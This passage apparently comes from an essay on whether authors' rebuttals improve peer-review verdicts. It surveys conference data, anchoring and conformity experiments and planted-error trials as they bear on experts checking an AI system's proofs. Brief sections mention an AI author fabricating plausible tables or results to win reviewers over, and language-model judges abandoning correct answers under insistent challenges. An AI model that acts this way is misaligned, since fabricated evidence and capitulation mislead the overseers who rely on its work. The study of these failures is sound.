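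At ACL, the scores that rose went from an average of 2.65 to 3.76, and those that fell went from 4.17 to 3.04. Reviewers at both ends mostly moved towards the middle, which they might have done after reading each other's reviews. The even split between raised and lowered scores therefore doesn't show that the rebuttals were good at exposing flaws.

SAT 2022, a small conference on logical satisfiability, offers better evidence that bad replies can count against a paper. Mean scores rose for 16 papers and fell for nine. Dershowitz and Verma attribute most of the decreases to unsatisfactory rebuttals, and about a third to problems that other reviewers had pointed out. Nine papers is a tiny sample, so this evidence is only suggestive.

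### Are rebuttals worth the effort?

Dershowitz and Verma think most rebuttals are wasted effort. They count a rebuttal as effective only if the conference accepted the paper, the original reviewers' mean score rose by at least 0.1, and none of those reviewers lowered a score. They also exclude papers that gained a favourable late review, and require at least one reviewer's score to have moved further from the original mean. The last condition is meant to rule out score changes made only to agree with other reviewers.

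Only 24 papers at ACL 2018 passed, and eight or nine of those would probably have been accepted anyway, which leaves about 1% of submissions. The same method gives 3.7% for CHI 2020 and 3.6% for CHI 2021. CHI has since replaced rebuttals with a system in which authors revise and resubmit their papers.

FSCD 2022, a conference on logic and computation, had 59 submissions. Dershowitz's slides, *Rebutting Rebuttals*, summarise the 33 rebuttals for papers at risk of rejection. Scores rose for nine papers, fell for five and stayed the same for 19. FSCD accepted seven of the nine, but three of those had risen only because the reviewer with the lowest score raised it to match the next lowest, and one or two more would probably have got in anyway. Dershowitz concludes that the rebuttals helped two or three papers and hurt one or two.

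The requirement that a reviewer move away from the mean makes these estimates too low. For example, two reviewers might give a sound paper a 5 while a third misreads a definition and gives it a 2. If the author points out the mistake and the third reviewer raises the score to 5, the rebuttal has done what it should, but Dershowitz and Verma would not count it because the reviewer moved towards the others. The requirement removed 64 papers at ACL, and nobody knows how many of them were cases like this.

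They also measure success by acceptance rather than correctness. They count the papers that suffered from a disappointing rebuttal as a harm, but if a paper was flawed and the author's poor answer revealed it, rejection was one of the best possible results of the exchange. They are right that accepting one paper usually means rejecting another when places are limited, but a developer checking an AI system's proofs has no such quota.

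Liu and colleagues report that 96% of authors surveyed for PLDI 2015, a programming-languages conference, agreed that they should be able to rebut their reviews, and 88% agreed strongly. Only 44% thought their reviews were constructive and professional, and 41% thought their reviewers had enough expertise. A programme chair of a 2013 language-processing conference called the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors".

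Authors may also overestimate what a rebuttal can do. The 2017 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had no rebuttals, and its organisers asked authors whether a rebuttal would have helped. About 30% of less experienced authors and 20% of experienced authors believed they could have persuaded the reviewers to accept their paper. Those shares are several times Dershowitz and Verma's estimates for any conference they studied, although some of those authors may have been right that their reviewers had made a mistake.

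## What moves a score: the reply, the first impression or the other reviewers

The author's reply, a second look at the paper and the other reviews can each change a reviewer's score. A developer who hopes that replies will improve experts' verdicts on an AI system's work needs to know how much the replies contribute, since experts could reread the work and see each other's reviews without them.

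A randomised experiment would be the cleanest way to test what moves a score. Some reviewers would see only the reply, some only the other reviews, and some nothing new, and all would then score the paper again. Conferences usually show reviewers the reply and the other reviews during the same period, so researchers have mostly had to infer the cause from review records. If first impressions determine the outcome, the first reviews alone should predict which scores will change. If the other reviewers do, a reviewer's score should move towards theirs. If the reply matters, among reviewers who started in the same position, those who received better replies should raise their scores more often.

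### Predicting who will change

In 2019 Gao and colleagues looked for these traces in the ACL 2018 reviews. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score after the rebuttal. One version used only the reviewer's own score, the other reviewers' scores and the differences between them. Another used only software ratings of the reply's length, specificity, politeness, convincingness and similarity to the review.

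The researchers measured accuracy with the macro F1 score. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to each of the three outcomes, so a model can't do well just by predicting that nobody will change.

| What the model knew | All papers studied | Borderline papers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always predicts "no change") | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| The reply | 0.336 | 0.343 |
| The scores | 0.526 | 0.495 |
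| The scores and the reply | 0.540 | 0.522 |

Adding the reply to the scores improved the predictions by a statistically significant but tiny amount. The reply helped a little more with borderline papers, whose first scores averaged between 3 and 4.5 out of 6. By far the best predictor was the gap between a reviewer's score and the average of the others. Reviewers who had scored a paper lower than their colleagues tended to raise their scores, and those who had scored it higher tended to lower them.

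The model measured replies crudely, so these results don't show that replies hardly matter. The software that scored how convincing a reply was had been trained on arguments from web debate forums. When three people picked the more convincing of two sentences from the replies, they agreed only 64% of the time. The model also didn't measure whether a reply was right, so an author who supplied a missing proof step in one correct line might get little credit for it.

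The gap between scores is ambiguous too. A reviewer who gives a 2 when everyone else gives a 4 has colleagues who liked the paper, but also started with a low score and may have misread the paper. If the author corrects the misreading, the reviewer might go up to 4 without looking at another review.

Gao and colleagues called the influence of the other reviews "peer pressure" and concluded that the main bias in the process was conformity, in which reviewers move their scores towards those of the other reviewers. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist who studies peer review, objected to the phrase. Gao, Eger and colleagues conceded in a published clarification, *Additional Notes*, that it could mislead. They had meant any incentive to reach a consensus, which area chairs often create on purpose by calling for discussion when scores are far apart. They also acknowledged that they could not tell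 from their data whether reviewers respond to the arguments in colleagues' reviews or only to the scores. They suggested an experiment in which some reviewers see only the scores and others see only the comments.

A reviewer who learns from a colleague that a key lemma is false should lower the score, but one who lowers it only because the other scores are lower may be giving up a correct verdict. The original paper proposed hiding the reviews from the other reviewers, so that they could change their scores only in response to the author's reply. This would keep reviewers from copying each other's scores, but also from learning about errors their colleagues had found.

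### What the first review gives away

Louis and colleagues had far more data, with 73,000 records of a reviewer's scores before and after the rebuttal at ICLR 2024 and 2025. They removed the score from each review and had Gemini Flash 3.0, a Google language model, predict it from the text. The prediction sometimes differed from the real score. For example, a reviewer might give a paper a 5 but write about it the way reviewers who give a 6 usually do. Reviewers later raised their score in 31.9% of cases where the predicted score was higher than the real one, and in 8.3% of cases where it was lower.

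Some of these reviewers were probably willing to raise their scores before the author replied, and needed only an occasion to do so. Lu found a similar pattern at EMNLP 2025, where language models that read the review text predicted the final scores better than the initial ones.

But the text of the first review may also show which objections an author can answer. A reviewer who wants one more comparison with an existing method sounds friendlier than one who thinks the whole idea is mistaken, and is much easier to satisfy. In that case the reply still causes the score to rise, and the first review only shows that a rise is possible.

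Part of the difference between 8.3% and 31.9% may be a statistical artefact. A model's predicted scores tend to fall towards the middle of the scale, so they will often be above the low scores and below the high ones. Low scores also have more room to rise.

Louis and colleagues tested how much the exchange with the author helped predict which scores would move, using 6,705 cases with an active exchange. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen score that moved as more likely to move than a randomly chosen score that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Information from the first reviews gave an AUC of 0.747, and a minimal version of that information gave 0.696. Adding the exchange raised the AUC from 0.747 to 0.804.

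Replies could still account for a large part of the movement. If a reviewer asks for a definition that nearly every author would provide, and raises the score after getting it, a model could predict that increase from the first review alone, even though the reviewer would not have raised the score without the reply. The extra accuracy also doesn't come only from the author's replies, because the exchange includes the reviewer's comments.

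### Why bad replies are easier to recognise than good ones

Louis and colleagues also examined which features of an exchange go with a change in score. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, listed 44 features from completed exchanges, and Gemini then tested them without knowing what had happened to the scores. About two of the 44 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. They also checked whether each result held across models and in a year of data they had set aside. Twenty-three features passed, and these mostly describe ways in which a rebuttal fails.

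A likely reason is that bad replies look much the same whatever the subject. An author who dodges a question about a proof writes much like one who dodges a question about a dataset. A good reply has to supply the particular fact the reviewer was missing, which no list of general features can include. Even a perfect answer may not change the score if the reviewer has two other complaints or finds the topic dull. A reply that avoids the main objection gives the reviewer no reason to change the score.

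The results in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* are consistent with this. Kargaran and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the authors' answers to each criticism in a sample of 4,000 ICLR papers. They then fitted a statistical model much like Gao and colleagues', and again the strongest predictors were the reviewer's own first score and the other reviewers' average score. Specific, "evidence-backed" answers were associated with score increases, while vague defences of the paper were associated with unchanged scores.

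The associations with reply style were weak, however. In predicting an increase, the other reviewers' average had a weight of 0.55 and evidence-backed answers had a weight of 0.23, though the latter varied by about 0.10 between runs of the analysis. A bare "we agree" or "we disagree" had a weight of 0.19. Such answers also counted as vague defences, which had a weight of −0.29, so the positive weight doesn't mean they did well overall.

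Kargaran and colleagues checked the form of the evidence but not whether it was true. GPT-4o read the conversation and chose from a list that included technical details, new tables, new experiments and citations. Under those instructions, a table of invented numbers or a derivation with a sign error counts as evidence-backed. The labels agreed with those of human annotators 81% of the time, but the humans worked from the same kind of list. Specific detail is some evidence that an experiment was run if the author had to run it to fill in the table. It is much weaker evidence from an AI author that can write a plausible table in seconds.

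Gao and colleagues themselves rated ACL authors' replies to about 300 criticisms on a scale from 1 to 10. The replies they rated as strong were longer, cited line numbers and figures, and often disagreed with the reviewer. The weak ones were usually polite and admitted the problem without explaining how the author would fix it. But if a paper has a fatal flaw, admitting it without offering a fix may be the most accurate reply. Reviewers with the same preferences would reward the author for arguing instead.

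*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a stricter test, Rebuttal Bench, built from published reviews and rebuttals. The person or AI system taking the test must decide whether the author resolved each concern, partly resolved it, left it unresolved or deflected it. Some of the rebuttals are fluent but substitute a weaker laboratory test for the one the reviewer requested. In some cases the reviewer says in a second round that they are satisfied, but the instructions forbid treating this as proof that the author resolved the concern, since a reviewer can be satisfied without the objection being answered. Even so, an author could fully answer an objection with a fabricated result.

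### Reviewers move closer together

Kargaran and colleagues also measured the average difference between each pair of reviewers' scores for the same paper. It fell by 10% after the rebuttal in 2024 and by 9% in 2025, and it fell much further for the best papers. ICLR presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for "spotlights" or full talks, called orals.

| ICLR 2025 papers | Average difference before | Average difference after | Fall |
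|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 1.54 points | 0.80 points | 48% |
| Spotlight | 1.70 | 1.26 | 26% |
| Poster | 1.48 | 1.25 | 16% |
| Rejected | 1.51 | 1.42 | 6% |
| Withdrawn | 1.35 | 1.34 | 1% |

Kargaran and colleagues interpret the large falls as a sign that reviewers of strong papers influence each other more. But ICLR chooses orals after the scores have settled. Suppose two papers both start with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 5. If the 5 rises to 8 on only one of them, that paper becomes a strong candidate for an oral, while the other may end up as a poster. The orals will then show more convergence even if their reviewers were no more open to influence than other reviewers.

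Replies can also bring scores together without reviewers conforming to one another. The reviewer with the lowest score usually has the most objections for the author to answer. If the answers are good, that score rises towards the others. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews, and they describe their findings as correlations.

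### Two experiments on colleagues' influence

Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues made such a comparison in *Social Influence among Experts*. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to judge 47 short research proposals. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range and set it entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores again and could change them.

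Reviewers who saw the invented scores changed their own in 47.1% of reviews, usually by one point, and all but one of these changes were towards the invented scores. Nobody changed a score in the 30 control reviews. The experiment included no author's reply and no argument from a colleague, so reviewers changed their scores in response to the numbers alone.

These reviewers may have been reasonable to adjust their scores. Everyone was anonymous, which removed most of the social pressure, and a reviewer who believes that several other experts disagree has a good reason to adjust. Teplitskiy and colleagues point out that a purely rational judge would have adjusted more often than these reviewers did. In ordinary reviewing, adjusting towards competent and independent colleagues should produce more helpful updates than harmful ones. Here the numbers were invented and carried no information about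 the proposals, but the reviewers could not tell.

Other reviewers' scores are weaker evidence when those reviewers rely on the same sources. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much ICLR reviewers repeated each other's criticisms of the same paper. In one version of the analysis, which compared sets of three reviews, the overlap rose from 12.2 for the 2026 meeting to 22.0 for 2027. If reviewers increasingly raise the same objection because they asked similar AI tools for help, a reviewer who defers to them is counting one opinion several times.

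The other experiment, reported in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), tested whether reviewers at ICML 2020 followed whoever spoke first in a discussion. The researchers selected 1,544 papers on which reviewers' initial scores differed, aiming for borderline cases. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable one to join. For the rest, they reversed the order. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

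The requests worked, as the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average first score of 4.03 in the favourable group and 2.76 in the other, on a six-point scale. If reviewers followed the first speaker, ICML should have accepted a larger share of the papers in the favourable group. It accepted 21% of that group and 25% of the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Average scores rose by 0.01 in both groups.

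The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues changed what a reviewer believed the others thought, while Stelmakh and colleagues changed only the order in which reviewers spoke. Reviewers could already read each other's reviews when the ICML discussions opened, so the first speaker's opinion was not new to them. They could have conformed strongly to the average in both halves of the trial without affecting the comparison between the halves. The spread of scores did shrink by about a fifth in each half, and the reviewers who opened the discussions also moved towards the average.

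The trial does not rule out other kinds of influence. Reviewers assigned to speak first may be less confident than people who choose to, and earlier studies that found herding often let participants choose. The shrinking spread also does not mean that the ICML reviewers became more accurate. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between different pairs, much as in the grant panels described earlier.

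Comparing these experiments with conference records hints at the role of replies. In Teplitskiy and colleagues' experiment, reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time and raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. If conformity were the main cause of score changes at ICLR, enthusiastic reviewers should often have lowered their scores. But nearly all the changes were increases, which suggests that something about dealing with the author raises ICLR scores. Conformity is a more natural explanation at ACL 2018 and in the ICML trial, where scores moved towards the middle from both sides. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment was quite different from conference reviewing. Its reviewers were medical researchers who judged short proposals and saw the unanimous opinions of invented colleagues.

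### A reply can predict an increase without causing it

*AgentReview* (2024) simulated a conference with language models as the participants and found that removing the rebuttal phase hardly changed the decisions. It suggests this could be due to anchoring, which Liu and colleagues have tested in human reviewers, or to replies improving all papers about equally, which would leave their ranking the same. But the same test also removed the later discussion between reviewers and the area chair, and language models may not respond to a rebuttal as people do.

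*How Effective is Your Rebuttal?* tries to infer causes from ICLR's records. It treats qualities such as clarity and directness as hidden variables, gives mathematical conditions under which data could reveal them, and reports distinct causal patterns behind successful rebuttals. These conclusions depend on assumptions about what else affects the scores. In a chapter revised in January 2026, Boudreau reviews randomised experiments in working peer-review systems and notes that researchers have done only limited causal work on peer review.

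A paper's soundness, which the records don't show, is the hardest common cause to rule out. Authors usually have the evidence to write specific replies when their paper is sound, and reviewers may also come to like a sound paper more when they reread it. Suppose that half of 100 disputed papers are sound, and that authors send specific replies for 80% of the sound papers and 30% of the flawed ones. The reviewers reread the papers without opening the replies, and raise their scores for 40% of the sound papers and 10% of the flawed ones. Scores will then rise for 32% of the papers with specific replies and 17% of the papers without them. Specific replies would appear to nearly double the chance of an increase, even though they had no effect. Adjusting for the first scores would remove only part of this difference, because first scores are a poor measure of soundness.

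The same records could come from reviewers who read every reply and raised their scores whenever they saw a table, whether or not its numbers were right. Specific replies would again correlate with higher scores, but some of the increases would go to flawed papers whose replies only sounded precise.

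## Whether reviewers update enough when the author is right

Reviewers can update too easily, for example by raising a score in response to any table of numbers, but authors more often complain that they wrote a strong reply and the reviewer ignored it. Reviewers keep most of their scores after rebuttals, and one suspected cause is anchoring, in which people reach their answer by adjusting an initial value too little.

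The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 gave a median estimate of 45%.

### What counts as too little

Liu and colleagues judge whether a reviewer adjusted too little by comparing the revised score with the score the same reviewer would have given if all the evidence had been in the paper from the start. Suppose a reviewer gives a proof a 3 because a step is missing, but would have given it a 6 with the step included. If the author supplies the step and the reviewer raises the score only to 4, the reviewer has anchored on the initial score.

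Anchoring keeps a reviewer's score near their first one, while conformity pulls it towards the other reviewers' scores. A reviewer who stays at 3 because the author's step is wrong has not anchored, since they would have given no higher score if they had seen the same step on a first reading.

Reviewers may also penalise an author for having made a mistake. Even after the author repairs the broken proof, a reviewer might stop at 5 because someone who made one error may have made others. Liu and colleagues treat this as an opinion about the author, separate from anchoring, which concerns the paper.

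Conference records can't distinguish reviewers who update too little from those who update appropriately. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* found that a reviewer's first score strongly predicted later score changes, but this would be true even if every reviewer responded perfectly to the evidence.

Experts can anchor on numbers when they judge research. Bornmann and Ganser (2025), in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, surveyed 12,041 researchers about papers they had cited. Some received a randomly chosen access code between 1 and 99, said whether the paper's quality was above or below that number, and then rated the paper from 1 to 100. Each extra ten points on the code raised the rating by about one point, or by 0.7 points if the researchers knew the code was an anchor. The study did not detect a smaller effect among researchers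 who knew the paper well.

This effect is small and comes from an irrelevant number that someone else supplied. A reviewer's first score summarises their own reading of the paper, so it could be a stronger anchor. Bornmann and Ganser also point out that an anchor might change only how people use a rating scale, without changing their opinion of the paper.

### The frozen figure

Liu and colleagues tested whether reviewers anchor on their own first scores. They recruited 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, from nine US universities. All had published in the previous five years. Each participant met an experimenter on Zoom for half an hour and reviewed the same short paper as if for a large AI conference. The researchers had invented the paper, which described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites.

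The paper appeared on a web page, and its main result was an animated graph. The 54 people in the control group saw the working animation, which showed the tool improving a measure from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw only a frozen frame, which showed an improvement from 2.21 to 2.23. The text around the graph was vague enough to fit either version.

Everybody scored the paper overall from 1 to 10 and rated five aspects of it from 1 to 4. One of these, "evaluation", was how well the evidence supported the conclusions. They were also asked on the form to comment on the animated figures, or to write "N/A" if they had not seen one.

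If participants in the frozen-figure group asked before submitting a review whether they were supposed to see an animation, the experimenter pretended not to know. When someone submitted a review with "N/A", the experimenter acted confused and said there should have been an animation. The experimenter had secretly switched the web page to the working version by then. The participant reloaded it, saw the much better result, and revised the review.

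The experimenters told participants that the study was about how new types of media affect reviews. People who knew it was about anchoring might have deliberately changed their scores. The supposed technical fault also meant that reviewers had no mistake to blame on the authors. It gave every reviewer the same relevant correction, whatever they had written, so both groups ended up judging the same paper. Real rebuttals can't do this, because authors write them in answer to particular reviews, and a control group that has not yet reviewed the paper gives them nothing to answer. After each session the experimenters asked participants about the deception, and they did not have to exclude anyone for guessing the study's purpose.

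### The results

Liu and colleagues compared the groups using the Vargha–Delaney *A*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen control reviewer gave a higher score than a randomly chosen reviewer from the other group, with a tie counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that neither group tended to score higher, and 1 would mean that every control reviewer scored higher than every reviewer in the other group.

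| Frozen-figure group's scores | Their mean | Control mean | *A* | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, overall | 5.52 | 6.04 | 0.59 | 0.48–0.69 | 0.058 |
| First, evaluation | 1.91 | 2.35 | 0.64 | 0.54–0.73 | 0.0096 |
| Revised, overall | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.61 | 0.61 |
| Revised, evaluation | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.49 | 0.38–0.59 | 0.61 |

The frozen figure lowered the evaluation scores, as the researchers intended. A gap that large would be rare if the figure made no difference (*p* = 0.0096). The figure's effect on the overall scores was smaller and less certain. After the frozen-figure group saw the working animation, their scores were statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. The gap in average evaluation scores closed completely, and the gap in average overall scores closed by about three-quarters.

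Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall scores, nine by one point and six by two, although the paper's main result had become about twenty times larger. But little change was needed, because the control group, who saw the better figure from the start, rated the paper only half a point higher on average. Without that comparison, an analyst might well have called the other 39 reviewers stubborn. Low rates of score change at conferences are therefore weak evidence of anchoring. Reviewers may keep their scores because the reply, though correct, concerns something that matters little to their overall opinion.

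### How much anchoring the trial could have missed

The trial found no evidence of anchoring, but it was too small to rule it out. With complete anchoring, every reviewer in the frozen-figure group would have kept their first overall score. The comparison with the control group would then have given the *p* of 0.058 in the table's first row, which narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold.

Liu and colleagues aimed for a sample that could detect a difference of 0.25 points between the groups' overall scores. They acknowledge that the scores varied more than they had assumed from ICLR's data. A rough calculation from the actual spread suggests that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 points. The frozen figure itself had lowered overall scores by only 0.52 points. The extra spread explains only part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.7, so the original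 target looks optimistic.

The evaluation scores are more informative. The first gap on this measure was clear, so the trial would probably have detected reviewers refusing to change their scores at all. It could still have missed partial anchoring. The interval for the revised scores reaches 0.59, compared with a starting gap of 0.64, so it allows for reviewers who moved only about a third of the way. The researchers had not planned this analysis, since their registered plan covered only the overall scores, but evaluation was the obvious aspect to examine because the figure was the paper's main evidence.

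Unsure reviewers may anchor more. Among the 13 people in each group who reported low confidence, revised overall scores averaged 5.62 and control scores 6.15, while confident reviewers in both groups averaged 6.00. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. If real, it would matter because experts who check an AI system's proof may often be unsure of their first verdict.

### A true correction that nobody disputed

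Authors can rarely offer a correction as clear-cut as the repaired figure in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers could see that the new result was better without following an argument, and they had no mistake to admit because they had read the faulty page correctly. A reviewer who has misread a proof must accept that the review was wrong, sometimes in front of colleagues and an area chair. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers might hold on to their positions more when others can see them, and they deliberately left this pressure out of the experiment.

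The experimenter also asked each participant to look again and edit their review minutes after writing it. Conference reviewers may return to a paper weeks later or not at all. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers took part in the discussion after the rebuttals for only 34% of reviews. A correct rebuttal doesn't help the author if the reviewer never reads it, even though that failure isn't anchoring.

Some participants said they had no context for judging whether the paper's result was impressive, even after the correction. Specialists in the subject might have reacted more strongly to both versions of the figure, and a larger difference between the two reactions would have given the trial a better chance of finding anchoring.

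These limits all concern how well reviewers respond to correct replies. In the earlier terms, the trial bears on *a*, the share of wrongly rejected sound works that replies persuade a reviewer to accept. It doesn't estimate *x*, the share of rightly rejected flawed works that replies persuade a reviewer to accept. Anchoring would tend to lower both, because a reviewer who adjusts too little is less likely to be persuaded by any reply, whether or not it is correct. The absence of anchoring therefore helps only if reviewers can tell true corrections from false ones.

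The participants had no way to do that. They believed the second figure because the page displayed it and the experimenter vouched for it. There were no underlying data for them to see, because the researchers had made up both figures. If an author had replaced a weak but accurate graph with a fabricated one, these reviewers would presumably have raised their scores just as much.

### The missing false reply

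In the counterpart to this trial, reviewers who had correctly rejected a flawed paper would read a convincing but false reply, and any move towards acceptance would be a mistake. Neither an experiment of this kind with human reviewers nor a replication of the original trial seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Working conferences and journals are poor places to test whether reviewers update enough when the author is right. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau identified 52 published studies that randomised some part of a live review system, and notes that such studies do not observe the true quality of the work.

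The closest substitutes use AI systems as judges. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that two language models raised their scores by an average of 0.53 points out of 10 after confident replies that contained no new evidence. Those replies were unsupported but not necessarily false, because some of the models' original criticisms may have been mistaken.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight language models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The first model was right in about half the pairs, and the other model was right in the rest. Sometimes the first model received the conflicting answer as a follow-up from a user, much as a reviewer receives a rebuttal. At other times it saw both answers side by side and chose between them. The comparison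 resembles the one in the frozen-figure trial, but it includes false challenges as well as true ones.

| How the model met the other answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 55.7% | 31.1% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Follow-up with the answer only, in neutral wording | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Follow-up insisting on the answer ("The answer should be C") | 92.9% | 75.7% |

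Seven of the eight models changed their answers more often when full reasoning came in a follow-up than when the same reasoning was presented side by side. This is the opposite of anchoring, which would have kept them closer to their first answers. The extra changes corrected some wrong answers but lost even more right ones. Flat insistence persuaded the models most often, but it raised accuracy less than full reasoning did because it also made them abandon three-quarters of their right answers.

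The models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned right ones under every format, so the challenges raised accuracy in a sample where about half the first answers were right. A more accurate judge has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong ones to correct. For challenges to help a judge who starts out right 70% of the time, the rate of correcting wrong answers must be more than about 2.3 times the rate of abandoning right ones, and the ratio was below 2 in all four formats. If the rates stayed the same, full reasoning in a follow-up would lead this judge to correct about 20 wrong answers out of every 100 answers and abandon about 32 right ones.

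These models date from 2024 and 2025, and answering a multiple-choice question is much simpler than refereeing a proof. Kim and Khashabi also warn that small changes in wording could alter the results considerably. Human experts may resist only false replies more than the models did, or they may resist both false and true ones more. We can't tell which from the frozen-figure trial, because its reviewers never saw a false reply that they had any chance of catching.

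## Which errors reviewers find, and what the author's answer adds

An author can only answer objections that somebody has raised, so the exchange starts with what reviewers notice on first reading. Researchers at medical journals have measured this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. On average, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

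### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a clinical trial claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine. They put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it and sent it to all 262 reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 199 of whom returned a recommendation. Sullivan (2024), in *Our system of Peer Review is flawed; how might AI help?*, reproduces the results. The 15 reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for a revision found 30%, and the 117 who recommended rejection found 39%. Sixty-eight per cent of the reviewers didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

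In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. The researchers also varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names and whether they had to sign their reports, but neither made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses found. Reviewers who did not know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. Knowing the names may therefore have affected recommendations without helping reviewers find weaknesses, although the uncertainty interval for the difference in odds just reached "no effect".

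In the largest trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Training some of the reviewers between papers had little effect.

| Trial | Reviews analysed | Major errors or weaknesses planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 199 | 10 | about 34% |
| Godlee et al. | 221 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
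| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 per paper | 9 per paper | 2.58–3.0 (29–33%) |

The numbers of reviews for the BMJ trial come from *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review. It also gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, where reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, so some found almost none and others found at least half.

The BMJ reviewers were best at spotting a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error probably led some reviewers to recommend rejection, though those who already disliked the paper may also have looked harder for errors.

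Reviewers can reach the right verdict without finding most of the errors, because one fatal error is enough to reject a paper. Only 15 of Baxt's 199 reviewers would have accepted his paper without revision. But the reviewers who asked for a revision had found, on average, only three of the ten major errors. If an author fixed those three and resubmitted, a reviewer who checked only the points in the original report would see every objection met and might accept a paper that still had seven major errors.

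Several reviewers together will find more errors than one. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, they would find 66% of the errors between them. But some errors are harder to find than others, which reduces the gain. If each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each error in the easier half and a 5% chance for each in the harder half, each still finds 30% on average, but the three together find only 53%.

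None of these trials included a reply from the author, so they measured only the reviewers' first reading. The papers were medical studies that contained many more serious errors than a typical submission.

### Errors that survive review

At the large machine-learning conferences, reviewers read each paper and then discuss it with the authors. The errors in accepted papers are therefore those that remained after both steps, plus any that the authors added in the final version.

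Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, searched for such errors in 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). They built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and a second tried to remove false alarms.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most of them minor, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. It flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them, so it probably missed many real mistakes too.

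Bianchi and colleagues counted a mistake as substantive if it could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that wasn't obvious, so their figures don't mean that a quarter of ICLR papers reach false conclusions. One mistake they counted was in an ICLR 2018 paper that gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

An error in an ICLR 2021 paper is closer to the kind that matters for a correct verdict. The paper used a function to combine information about certain nodes of a graph into a single output, and claimed that different graphs always give different outputs. The proof assumed that the function never gives the same output for two different collections of node descriptions. The authors inferred from this that two graphs with the same output must have the same nodes. But the assumption only guarantees that the collections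 of descriptions match, and different nodes can have the same descriptions, so the step is invalid whether or not the theorem has another proof.

The journal TMLR had a higher share of papers with a substantive flag than the conferences did, even though its authors can revise during review. This comparison is weak evidence about how well revision removes errors, because the three samples cover different years and the venues have different rules about appendices.

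Some mistakes go unnoticed for years. In 2015, ICLR published Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms for training neural networks, with a proof that it converges under certain conditions. Three years later, Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed at ICLR that the proof was wrong and gave a simple problem on which Adam fails.

Formal checking in Lean turns up more errors, though often small ones. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from one of the most selective journals in mathematics. In seven of them, the theorem is false as written because an assumption is missing, though most of the missing assumptions were trivial. *KAPPA* (2026) used language models and Lean to check three statistics papers with published corrections. It found all the known errors and nine further problems, including two theorems that are false as stated.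 *ProofLoom* (2026) reports 28 discrepancies in 22 of 33 sets of results on optimisation, two-thirds of them from a textbook. The discrepancies include proof gaps and formulas that don't match the algorithm.

An author could fix many of these problems with one line, if asked. A referee who accepted a paper with a trivial missing assumption was hardly wrong about its main claim. The two false theorems are more worrying, but the researchers chose papers with known errors, so we can't tell from their results how common false theorems are.

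### What another reader could find without asking

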